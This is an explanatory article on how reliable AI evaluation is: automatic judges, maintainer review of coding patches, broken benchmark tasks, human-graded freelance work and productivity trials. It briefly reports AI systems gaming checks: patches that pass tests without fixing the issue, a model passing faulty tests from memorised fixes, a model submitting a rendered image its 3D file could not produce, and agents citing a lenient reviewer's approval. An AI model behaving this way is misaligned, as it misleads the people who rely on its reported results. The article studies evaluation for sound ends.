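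*LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) found a similar result when it used AI models to look for faulty items in BLiMP, a grammar benchmark made of paired sentences. The models' choice of the better sentence matched the human majority on 94–95% of pairs, slightly more often than a panel of five people did. But a panel of models flagged only 1.7% of the pairs as faulty, when 5.5% were. Software that approved every pair would have been right about 94.5% of the time.

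An automatic judge and human raters can give similar average scores while disagreeing on many individual answers. *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026) compared the two on answers from a chatbot about university policy, using a scale from 0 to 2. On whether answers were grounded in the official documents, the judge averaged 1.67 and people averaged 1.63, because many individual errors cancelled out. The kappa for agreement on individual answers was only 0.40. On correctness, the judge was more lenient, averaging 1.44 against 1.24 from people, with a kappa of 0.14. A developer therefore needs to see both the agreement on individual outputs and the difference in averages.

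### What validation studies have found

Automatic judges do best when they have a reference answer. In *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* (2026), two people and an automatic judge marked 400 short answers against known solutions, and the judge agreed with each person about as well as the two people agreed with each other. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) got a similar result with five experts on the harder task of marking scientific laws that models proposed. *VERA-MH* (2026) covers the safety of simulated mental health conversations, and *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) classified what models do when a user disputes a claim.

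| Study | Judge with people | People with one another |
|---|---|---|
| *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* | 0.93 and 0.97 | 0.95 |
| *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* | 0.77 to 0.84 | 0.62 to 0.91 |
| *VERA-MH* | at least 0.77 | 0.77 |
| *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* | 0.52 | 0.54 |

All the figures are corrected for chance, but they also depend on how varied the marks are, so small differences between rows mean little. It is more useful to compare the figures within each row. One judge's kappa was only 0.52, but two trained people using the same instructions reached just 0.54, because the categories were hard to apply. The judge was therefore not unusually bad, but that doesn't make a score based on its verdicts any more trustworthy.

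Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026) used an automatic judge on a much larger scale in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*. They ran 48,540 simulated conversations with ten models to test 809 behaviours, such as whether a model encourages users to examine their own reasoning. Reading them all would take one person about two working years at five minutes each. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna judged every conversation instead, and 19 outside experts reviewed a sample.

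The judge matched the experts' majority verdict in 83.3% of cases, with a kappa of 0.667. Pairs of experts agreed less often, giving the same verdict 44% to 73% of the time on the four behaviours that several experts marked, with alpha between 0.12 and 0.54. The judge's higher agreement is not so surprising, because a majority verdict is steadier than any one expert's opinion. When the judge marked 240 conversations three times each, it gave the same verdict all three times for 82.5% of them.

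This is decent evidence that the judge's scores aren't random, but the experts reviewed only 18 of the 809 behaviours. GPT-5.6 Luna was also one of the ten models tested, and it and its sibling GPT-5.6 Terra took the top two places, both for showing helpful behaviour and for avoiding harmful behaviour. They may well deserve those places, but a judge that was lenient towards its own family's style would produce the same ranking, and we can't tell which explanation is right from one overall agreement figure.

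Researchers can test for such favouritism by calculating the judge's agreement with human annotators separately for each model's answers. In the study of short answers, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash was the judge and showed no sign of favouring itself. Its kappa with one of the annotators was 0.97 on its own answers and 0.98 on GPT-4o's. *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (2025) avoided the issue by never letting a judge mark its own responses. On cognitive qualities, its judges agreed fairly well with the human experts on how the models ranked, but not on how high their scores should be. On safety, they agreed poorly on both.

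### When the experts disagree

Every check so far takes the experts' verdict as the standard. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) tested whether experts agree on a verdict. Three certified psychiatrists practised with a shared rubric for 90 minutes. Each then scored 360 AI responses to invented mental health messages on eight qualities, from 1 to 5, without knowing which model had written which response.

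They barely agreed. The researchers measured reliability with the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of variation in marks that comes from real differences between the responses. It ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 across the eight qualities, and anything below 0.40 usually counts as poor. Disagreement was greatest for responses that risked reinforcing hallucinations or supporting suicidal thoughts, and smallest for those about ADHD.

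The psychiatrists agreed least (alpha = −0.20) on boundaries, which covers how clearly a response states the limits of what an AI can offer. One psychiatrist gave 92% of the responses a 2, while another gave marks of 3, 4 or 5. Interviews showed that the strict psychiatrist gave a response high marks only if it explicitly reminded the user that it was written by an AI and not a professional. The lenient one was satisfied if the response suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. If a pass required a 3, about 100% of responses would pass by the lenient psychiatrist's marks and at most 8% by the strict one's, so an average of the two wouldn't reflect either psychiatrist's standard.

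The low correlations probably exaggerate the disagreement somewhat. On average, marks differed from the group's mean by only about half a point on the five-point scale. When most responses get similar marks, even small differences between raters lower the correlation, and with only three raters, one unusual rater has a large effect. But the split over boundaries is too consistent to dismiss as noise.

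The clinicians in *VERA-MH* reached an agreement of 0.77 in the same broad field. Their rubric had been revised several times to narrow the questions and put them in a fixed sequence, whereas the psychiatrists were rating broad qualities such as empathy. So experts can agree on mental health responses if the questions are specific enough. But the person writing the questions may build one side of a disagreement into the rubric. For example, raters would agree very closely on whether a response states that it comes from an AI, but using that question as a criterion would adopt the strict psychiatrist's view.

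How a developer should handle disagreement between experts depends on its cause. If the experts understood the instructions differently, better instructions help. Wilde and colleagues raised alpha for source types from 0.74 to 0.82 by refining their guidelines, and sent the remaining disputes to a senior expert. Using a senior expert works for factual questions, where a more experienced person is more likely to be right, but on a question of values it replaces three opinions with one. Jafari and colleagues recommend preserving such disagreements instead of averaging them away. A developer could report the pass rate under each standard so that readers can see how much the rates differ. Inconsistent expert verdicts also set a noise ceiling, the best result even a perfect judge could get, because no judge can match two people who give opposite verdicts on the same output.

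### Correcting a biased pass rate

Once there is a set of labels that people accept, a developer can use it to correct the judge's score as well as to test the judge. Take the judge from the table and let it mark 1,000 further outputs from the same model, of which it passes 60%. The 200 labelled outputs show that it passes 90% of good work (its sensitivity) and rejects 70% of bad work (its specificity), so it wrongly passes the other 30% of bad work. If the true share of good work is θ, then:

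judge's pass rate = 0.90 × θ + 0.30 × (1 − θ) = 0.30 + 0.60 × θ

The raw score is too high for weak models and too low for strong ones. If 20% of a model's work is good, it would score 42%, and if 95% is good, it would score 87%. The two errors cancel out only when 75% of the work is good. A real gain of 10 points raises the score by only 6, so progress looks slower than it is.

Solving the equation for θ gives the misclassification correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply to AI judges:

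θ = (pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1) = (0.60 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.70 − 1) = 50%

Prediction-powered inference is simpler and subtracts the judge's average error from its pass rate. Of the 200 labelled outputs, the judge passed 120 and the experts passed 100, so the judge's pass rate was 10 points too high. Subtracting 10 points from 60% gives 50% again.

The two methods differ in precision. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, derive formulas for their uncertainty, which give these results for the example:

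| Method | Estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone, 1,000 outputs | 60% | 1.5 points |
| Experts alone, 200 outputs | 50% | 3.5 points |
| Misclassification correction | 50% | 5.2 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 50% | 3.4 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, judge weighted optimally | 50% | 2.9 points |

Using the judge alone gives the most precise estimate, but that estimate is wrong. Correcting for the judge's misclassifications gives a less precise estimate than ignoring the judge altogether, because dividing by 0.60 magnifies the sampling error.

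Plain prediction-powered inference hardly improves on using the expert labels alone either. Its standard error is √(0.24/1,000 + 0.19/200), where 0.24 is the variance of the judge's verdicts and 0.19 is the variance of its errors. The experts' labels have a variance of 0.25, so the judge's errors vary nearly as much as the labels it is supposed to predict.

The optimally weighted version discounts the judge to allow for this:

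θ = experts' pass rate on the 200 + λ × (judge's pass rate on the 1,000 − judge's pass rate on the 200)

Setting λ to 0 ignores the judge, and setting it to 1 gives the plain method. The best value here is about 0.52, which gives a standard error of 2.9 points. Experts alone would need about 290 labels to match that, so running the judge on 1,000 outputs has saved about 90 expert labels. Running it on an unlimited number of outputs would raise the saving to only about 120. A judge that was right 95% of the time on both good and bad work would save over 400, even with 1,000 outputs. Spending money to improve a mediocre judge can therefore help more than spending it to run the judge more often.

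Lee and colleagues worked out when the misclassification correction beats using the same labels alone. If half the outputs are good, the judge has to be right at least 85% of the time on both good and bad outputs, even with unlimited outputs to mark. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two responses, was accurate enough. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

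One advantage of the misclassification correction is that it stays accurate when the share of good work changes, provided the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Suppose the next batch of outputs is better, with 60% good work. The judge will pass 66%, and the misclassification correction turns this into the correct 60%. Plain prediction-powered inference gets 56% because it still subtracts the old average error of 10 points, although that error has shrunk to 6 points now that there is less bad work to pass by mistake.

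### When a new model makes different errors

That advantage depends on the judge's error rates staying the same, and a new model can change them. Suppose a new model's work is still 50% good, but its bad work is more persuasive, so the judge rejects only half of it. The judge now passes 70% of all the work. A developer who reuses the old correction calculates (0.70 + 0.70 − 1)/0.60, or 67%, and reports a false gain of 17 points. Without the correction, the false gain would have been 10 points. The correction enlarges it by dividing by 0.60, which is also why it magnified sampling error.

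Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two models on biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark with known answers. Google's Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B, but the raw scores with Mistral Large as the judge put Gemma 12.7 points behind. A misclassification correction that used the same error rates for both models put Gemma 33 points behind. Its interval ran from 19 to 49 points behind, which wrongly ruled out a lead for Gemma.

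The judge marked Gemma's answers much less accurately than Qwen's. Its sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 0 for a judge that guesses and 1 for a perfect one, was 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's. Correcting for each model separately removed the false confidence but left an interval from 64 points behind to 53 ahead, too wide to show which model was better. Optimally weighted prediction-powered inference, also with separate labels for each model, correctly put Gemma ahead, by 14.9 points, but its interval of 5.9 to 23.7 still missed the true figure.

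Comparing the judge's accuracy on the two models would have given a warning in biology, but the shared correction can be wrong even when that comparison finds no clear difference. This happened on the mathematics questions, where Gemma was 0.3 points ahead but the shared correction put it 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero.

Human labels can also be less reliable for some models than for others. The psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues' study disagreed more about some models than others, and they disagreed most about GPT-5 when rating boundaries. A reliability figure measured on one model's responses may therefore not apply to another's.

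Fiedler recommends measuring the judge's sensitivity and specificity on each model's outputs, publishing them with uncertainty intervals, and making a weaker claim when they differ between models. A developer would then need new expert labels for every release, an expense the judge was supposed to avoid. A token sample is not enough, because with 50 new labels, half of them on bad work, even a fall in specificity from 70% to 50% might not be distinguishable from chance.

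## Does work that passes automatic tests also satisfy experts?

Automatic tests of code check only the behaviour that somebody thought to test. The people who run a software project also want code that others can read, that follows the project's conventions and that doesn't cause trouble elsewhere. They decide what goes into the project, so their verdict is a natural outside check on a coding score.

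SWE-bench Verified, for years one of the most widely used coding benchmarks, has 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. Each problem is an issue (a bug report or feature request) that a programmer has already resolved. The model gets the text of the issue and the code from before the fix, and it writes a patch (a set of changes to the code) without seeing the tests that will check it. The patch passes if it makes the tests for that issue succeed without breaking any that succeeded before.

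### Maintainers review the patches

In March 2026 METR published a study in which four maintainers, who decide which changes a project accepts, reviewed such patches. Two of the maintainers were from scikit-learn, a machine learning library, one was from the documentation tool Sphinx, and one was from the testing tool pytest. They reviewed 296 patches that five AI models had written for 95 of the benchmark's issues. METR mixed in 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged, or added to their official code, and didn't tell the maintainers which patches came from models.

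The maintainers worked on GitHub as usual and either accepted each patch or requested changes. METR departed from normal practice in two ways. The maintainers couldn't run their projects' usual automated checks on such old versions of the code, so METR told them the patches had passed a set of tests. It also asked them to overlook missing tests because nobody had prompted the models to write any, and this allowance favoured the models.

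On average, the share of issues for which a maintainer would merge the model's patch was 24.2 percentage points below the benchmark score from automatic tests, with a standard error of 2.7. METR had already adjusted that figure in the models' favour to allow for the maintainers' inconsistency.

The adjustment was necessary because the maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, even though their own projects had merged every one. Some of the rejections reflect ordinary disagreement between reviewers, and some may reflect standards that have changed since. A model whose patches were as good as the human ones would also have about 68% of them accepted. METR treated this rate as the noise ceiling and divided each model's acceptance rate by it, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted gets an adjusted score of 50%. The benchmark scores need no adjustment, since all the human patches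 pass the tests.

Before the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. The two gaps imply that the models passed the tests on about 58% of issues and satisfied the maintainers on about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment. The 68% is rough because it comes from only 47 patches. Its standard error is about seven points, which METR's intervals don't include. But the true figure would have to be as low as 39% for the adjustment to close the gap completely.

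Dividing by 68% also assumes that maintainers never accept a patch they should reject. The division is the misclassification correction from the study of AI judges, with specificity set to 100%. If maintainers wrongly accepted 10% of bad patches, a 34% acceptance rate would mean that about 41% of the patches were good, not 50%. The true gap would then be larger than METR's estimate.

The maintainers also rated how close each patch was to something they would merge. The human patches averaged about 90%, so many of the rejected ones needed only small changes. In case the maintainers had been too strict about details, METR repeated the analysis and counted a patch as a success if the maintainer rated it above 80%. About 85% of the human patches met that standard, but the models still scored only about half as high as they did on the automatic tests.

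### Reasons for rejection

The maintainers rejected patches for three main reasons. Some patches had poor code quality, such as being verbose or ignoring the project's conventions. Others broke code elsewhere in the project. The most serious failures didn't resolve the issue, even though they passed the tests meant to check this.

The reasons patches failed varied by model. Maintainers accepted only a slightly larger share of patches from Claude Opus 4 than from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many more of Opus 4's patches passed the tests and then failed on code quality alone. The benchmark score reflected real progress, but that progress did little to get more patches merged. Sonnet 4.5 improved on Opus 4 mostly in code quality. OpenAI's GPT-5 was substantially weaker on code quality than the Anthropic models.

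METR also converted both sets of verdicts into 50% time horizons:

| Model | Horizon by automatic tests | Horizon by maintainers' verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

GPT-5 ranks second on the tests but joint last by the maintainers' verdicts, so even the ranking may be unreliable when models differ in style. These estimates are crude because most of the benchmark's tasks are of similar length and METR had to extrapolate. METR stands by only one conclusion from them, that the tests greatly overstate the models' capability.

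The evidence that the tests also overstate how fast models are improving is weaker. Benchmark scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than maintainers' acceptance, with a standard error of 5.5 and a 95% interval from about −1 to 20. When METR kept only models that were the best available when released, the difference fell to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1. For scikit-learn, acceptance rose faster than the scores. Scores were still higher than acceptance rates in all three projects, by 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest.

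In METR's study, each model had one attempt and no feedback, whereas the human patches had been through the usual rounds of maintainer comments and revision before the projects merged them. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the quality problems, so it doesn't claim to have found a limit on what the models can do. The study also covers only one benchmark and one harness, and its newest model dates from September 2025. For the models tested, the 24-point gap is close to the relevant figure for a company that wants to merge AI patches without revision, but it probably exaggerates the problem for a company whose engineers will send patches back with comments.

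### Tests that reject correct work

METR counted every patch that failed the automatic tests as one the maintainers would have rejected. This had some support, because maintainers who reviewed a small set of failed patches covering 27 issues found only one issue where the tests had rejected a valid fix. OpenAI, which created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 after engineers screened 1,699 problems for faults, later judged the same tests much less favourably.

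OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). This rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because the audited problems were chosen for being ones a strong model struggled with. The 82 problems make up about 16% of the benchmark's 500.

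The most common fault, in 35.5% of the audited problems, was tests that accepted only one particular implementation. In a problem from the code checker pylint, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the issue never mentions. A model can fix the reported bug and still fail because it chose another name. Another 18.8% of the problems had tests for behavior the description didn't specify. One came from a human-written patch to the mathematics library SymPy that fixed three issues at once. The benchmark describes only one of those issues but tests for all three.

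These faults mean that METR probably counted some acceptable patches as failures, but they can't account for the whole gap. Suppose the models failed all 82 problems purely because of bad tests, and maintainers would have accepted those patches as often as the ones that passed. If the three projects are typical of the benchmark, METR's adjusted gap would shrink from 24 points to about 15, which still leaves a lot of work that passes the automatic tests but that maintainers don't want.

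Errors in opposite directions don't reliably cancel out. A model that solved every sound problem and none of the 82 faulty ones would score about 84%. By February 2026 the best published score was 80.9%, which left little room for honest improvement. But a model could also gain points by having seen the answers. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that its auditors considered almost impossible. In one of them, from the web framework Django, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only` that the issue doesn't specify. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned that parameter and the version of Django that introduced it. Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash could also reproduce details of some fixes from memory. Memory of a fix helps more on a faulty test than on a sound one, because knowing the original fix may be the only practical way to pass a faulty test.

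OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. After auditing SWE-Bench Pro too, OpenAI withdrew that recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents then investigated each flagged task, with a researcher making the final decision, and they found 200 broken tasks. Five engineers separately reviewed each flagged task and put the number at 249. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro is broken. Tasks that the filter missed got no further review, so the true figure could be higher.

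Besides tests that were too strict, the engineers in this audit found tests that checked so little that an incomplete fix could pass. They judged this to be the main fault in 9.4% of all the tasks, while the AI agents put it at only 4.1%. Such cases are easy to miss because a pass gives people less reason to look for a problem than an unexpected failure does.

The best models' pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro had meanwhile risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solved every sound task and failed every broken one would score 70%, so at least ten points of the 80.3% must come from broken tasks. A pass on one of those could reflect a test that checks too little, a lucky guess or a memorized answer as easily as a good solution.

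### Writing the maintainer's standard into the test

Because asking maintainers to read every patch from every model would be slow and expensive, Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, asked them to write down their standards in advance. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes how more than 20 open-source developers built 150 tasks from projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. For every task, the maintainer lists what a patch must do and divides the list into blockers, which a patch must satisfy to be merged, and lesser points of quality such as readability. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero, while the rest receive a weighted score on the lesser points.

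Several kinds of grader apply the list. Ordinary tests check the code's behaviour. Another check runs the model's own tests on the original faulty code, where they should fail, because a test that passes there has not detected the fault. A scope check penalises patches that change files unnecessarily. An AI model adapts the reference tests to each patch before they run, so that a correct solution doesn't fail because of an unexpected function name. An AI judge assesses style.

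In an example from Lu and colleagues, the task was to create one function for warning messages in a C++ project and use it everywhere. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long message but wrote the remaining lines straight to the error output. The program behaves identically, so a behavioural test would pass it. The maintainer made this a blocker because if anyone later changes where the function sends its warnings, only the first line of that message will go to the new place.

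The current version came out in October. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) describes larger tasks from 55% more projects, with 43% more blockers. Many of these test thoroughness: if the issue reports a bug in one place and the same bug exists in a neighbouring function, the model should fix both. The stricter standard affected some models far more than others:

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 |
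|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% |

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has since reached 49.1%, according to Mint's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 launched*. This score isn't the share of its patches that maintainers would merge, because a patch that clears every blocker can still lose marks for quality. The share that clears every blocker must be at least as high as the score and is probably higher. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* notes that Cognition reports this pass rate separately, and it is the better figure to compare with a maintainer's decision on whether to merge.

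METR suggests that better prompting would solve many of the quality problems. FrontierCode's prompts include each project's guidelines on style, testing and formatting, and models still fail about half the time or more. But FrontierCode's builders set out to make hard tasks, whereas the human fixes in METR's sample changed an average of only about 17 lines, so models might do well on ordinary issues when given such guidelines.

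It also matters whose standard the score represents. In 80% of the tasks in version 2.0, Cognition's reference solution differs from the change the project merged, often because reviewers found flaws in the original. This makes the test more careful, but it suggests that the standard is sometimes higher than the one maintainers normally apply. Indeed, METR's maintainers rejected nearly a third of their projects' own past code. Lu and colleagues report that FrontierCode wrongly passes bad solutions 81% less often than SWE-Bench Pro, which is encouraging. They don't report how often maintainers who read the patches blind would agree with the final verdict, which would be the direct check.

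### Paid work judged by people

Two prominent benchmarks of professional work use human judges instead of automatic tests. GDPval, which OpenAI released in September 2025, covers knowledge work in 44 occupations. Experts in each field write the tasks, and trained reviewers compare the model's work with a professional's. The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, uses 240 projects that freelancers had already completed for pay. Its main measure is the automation rate, the share of projects on which human judges think a reasonable client would consider the AI's work at least as good as the freelancer's.

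| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Source of tasks | Written by experts for the benchmark | Paid freelance projects |
| Range | 44 occupations | 23 fields, including architecture, 3D design, video, audio and data analysis |
| Success | Model's work beats or ties with a professional's | Model's work is at least as good as the professional's |
| Score | 70.9% (GPT-5.2 Thinking, December 2025) | 16.1% (Claude Fable 5, July 2026) |

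The GDPval figure is OpenAI's own, as Buntz (2025) reported in *How GPT-5.2 stacks up against Gemini 3.0 and Claude Opus 4.5*. OpenAI now also uses an internal successor to GDPval with longer assignments. *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 points higher than its predecessor on that test. This gives the improvement but not the score itself, so it can't be compared with the automation rate.

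The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports Remote Labor Index scores of 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5, compared with 2.5% for the best agent at the launch in October 2025. Fable 5's 16% covers only 218 of the 240 projects, because the US government restricted access to the model before the evaluation was complete. If it had failed the other 22, it would have scored 14.6%. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026) reports that Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project and the others $50, because its tokens cost more, so the comparison between models is not quite even. Each agent had up to 24 hours, and a second AI agent acted as a demanding client, sending work back for revision until it was satisfied or the budget ran out. These models therefore got something like the feedback that METR's study lacked, though from another AI.

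The kind of work helps explain why the GDPval score is over four times higher, even though Fable 5, the model with the lower score, is more recent. Many of the freelance projects require a model to operate specialist software and deliver several files that fit together, such as a floor plan, a 3D model and a set of rendered images. According to Scale AI, the median project involves 11.5 hours of professional work and is priced at $200. A project of that size can fail because of one bad file, even if the rest is excellent.

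The tests also differ in how much the model has to find out for itself. Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check* reports a criticism by the research firm SemiAnalysis that GDPval's prompts contain every detail the model needs, whereas gathering that information is a large part of most jobs. SemiAnalysis built its own test, GDPx, to include this work. In one assignment, the model has to search about 2,000 files for the facts of a private equity deal. The best model completes 12% of the work across eleven fields, and nearly every model scores zero in finance and law. These results are much closer to those of the Remote Labor Index than to GDPval's, though missing context can't be the only reason, because GDPx also differs from GDPval in length and difficulty.

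The way a benchmark combines marks can produce a similar difference within a single set of tasks. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports an October test of models on work that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, in which the leading models earned 65% of the available marks. When Epoch ran newer models a month later, none met the standard it expects of an employee. A report that earns two thirds of the marks may still need a colleague to redo it.

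These figures measure performance on particular kinds of work, not the share of jobs that AI can do. GDPval's 70.9% is for well-specified tasks with the background supplied, while the 16.1% is for whole freelance projects, in a sample that leans towards design and media. A model's trouble with 3D rendering, for example, is of little use to an accountant deciding what to delegate.

### When an AI judge replaces the client

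Human judging at this scale is expensive, which gives both benchmarks' makers a reason to want an automatic grader. For GDPval, disagreement among the experts limits how often a grader could match them. According to Under30CEO, they agreed with each other only 71% of the time on a subset of the tasks. If each verdict is a choice between two options, a grader that always sided with the majority of experts would match an individual expert between 71% and 82% of the time. The figure would be 71% if the experts are unanimous on some tasks and evenly split on the rest, and 82% if they disagree to the same degree on every task. A grader that agreed with experts about 70% of the time would therefore be close to the maximum in the first case and well below it in the second.

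The Center for AI Safety built and tested an AI judge for the Remote Labor Index, but its *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* concludes that human judges remain necessary. The Decoder reports that the AI judge ranked the models correctly but overstated their automation rates, by a factor of almost three for GPT-5.5 and about two and a half for Opus 4.8. Both models would have scored around 20% instead of 6% and 8%. According to 新智元, the Center had calibrated the judge on older models, so the calibration stopped working when new models made different mistakes.

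One project required a rendered image of a bathroom, based on a 3D model. GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture from an image generator alongside a crude, untextured 3D model that could never have produced it. A client would notice the mismatch on opening the 3D file and looking around. To do the same, an AI judge has to operate the design software, which is among the things current agents do worst. So the judge tends to be weakest on the same projects as the models it judges. A developer can use the judge to choose between two versions of a model, but shouldn't use its raw score to estimate how much freelance work a model can do.

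### Research judged by the people who did it

Scientific research is even harder to grade, because part of the job is deciding what would count as an answer. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question concerned the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when data no longer resembles what a model learned from. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for its own use of the model and further money for experiments. The researchers who wrote the two papers, and had already spent months on the questions, then reviewed what the agents wrote.

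The agents handled all the engineering, including debugging their computing environments and running hundreds of experiments, and produced complete papers. They might well have scored highly on a benchmark of research engineering. The authors still rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. One reviewer called the experiments and choices of method "bizarre". The other objected that an agent had tried a few signals that didn't work and concluded that no such signal exists.

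The agents' logs show that the research went wrong when the agents dropped sensible hypotheses, similar to the authors' own early ideas, after small and weak experiments. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. Both papers also ran over the nine-page limit, which would have been enough for the conference to reject them without a review.

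Several AI reviewers read the drafts as the agents worked. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance and raised many of the problems that the human experts later identified. However, it listed them among numerous minor complaints, and the agents responded by adding caveats rather than rethinking the research. A more lenient outside tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited it in their final reports. A developer using that tool as its automatic grader would have recorded two successes.

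Unlike METR's maintainers, these reviewers knew that an AI had written the work, and they may have favoured the approach they had taken themselves. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge both problems and the small sample. A repeat of one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and a different harness produced nearly all the same failures, which makes it less likely that one model or one set of tools caused them. Blind review would also have had drawbacks. Two NeurIPS committees that separately reviewed the same papers disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, so a developer that submits enough AI-written papers will eventually get one accepted.

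The study can't establish whether the stricter AI reviewer judged papers well. It correctly rejected two papers, but a reviewer that rejected everything would have done the same. Someone would also have to test it on papers that experts had accepted.

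## Do high scores carry over to people working with the model?

The agents that wrote the two rejected NeurIPS papers worked alone for days. Most people use a model in a more ordinary way: they describe a problem, read the reply and decide what to do with it. What matters to them is uplift, the change in what people achieve when they have the model, compared with not having it. A model's solo score, its result when it works alone, is a different quantity. A simple formula shows why:

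success with the model = a × b + (1 − a) × c

Suppose a model answers 90% of test questions correctly, and people answer 50% correctly without it. In conversation, the model is right only 70% of the time because people leave out details. They adopt its right answers 60% of the time, and they succeed in 30% of the cases where it is wrong. Their success rate with the model is then 51% (0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.3), one percentage point higher than without it.

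A model that scores poorly on its own can also help people a lot. If it suggests the correct fix for a bug only 30% of the time, but a programmer can test each suggestion in seconds, the suggestions are well worth having.

To measure uplift, researchers need to know how the same people would have done without the model, which nobody can observe. A randomised controlled trial addresses this by assigning access to the model at random. With enough people, the two groups differ on average only in their access, so the difference in their results estimates the uplift. Comparing keen AI users with people who avoid AI would mix the model's effect with differences in skill and enthusiasm.

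Randomisation doesn't remove every problem. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns about control participants who secretly use a chatbot, and about companies that update a model halfway through a trial. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 16 researchers who run these trials. The researchers' studies ranged from under 20 participants to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110. The interviewers call "human uplift study", the usual name for these trials, a misnomer because access to AI doesn't always improve people's results.

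### Experienced programmers

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) describes a trial that Becker, Rush and colleagues ran for METR with 16 programmers who had worked on their own large software projects for an average of five years. Each programmer listed real issues that needed fixing and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the programmer could use AI on that issue. When AI was allowed, programmers could use any tool or none, and most chose the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

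The programmers completed 246 tasks, 136 of them with AI allowed. After METR adjusted for difficulty, the tasks with AI allowed took 19% longer than those without it. The unadjusted difference was 34%, but random assignment had put slightly harder tasks in the AI group, judging by the programmers' own forecasts.

| | Effect of AI on time per task |
|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | 39% less |
| Forecast by machine learning experts | 38% less |
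| Forecast by the programmers | 24% less |
| Programmers' belief afterwards | 20% less |
| Measured | 19% more (interval 2% to 39% more) |

For a job that takes 100 minutes without AI, the programmers thought they were finishing in 80 minutes with it, but they were taking 119. Their forecasts of how long individual tasks would take were reasonably good, correlating with the real times at about 0.6 whether or not they could use AI. But a programmer does each task only once, with or without AI, and never sees how long the alternative would have taken.

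People also sometimes underestimate how much a tool helps them. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) contrasts METR's result with an earlier trial of GitHub Copilot, in which freelancers finished a small, self-contained task 56% faster but guessed they had gained about 35%. A staff survey of productivity could therefore be wrong in either direction.

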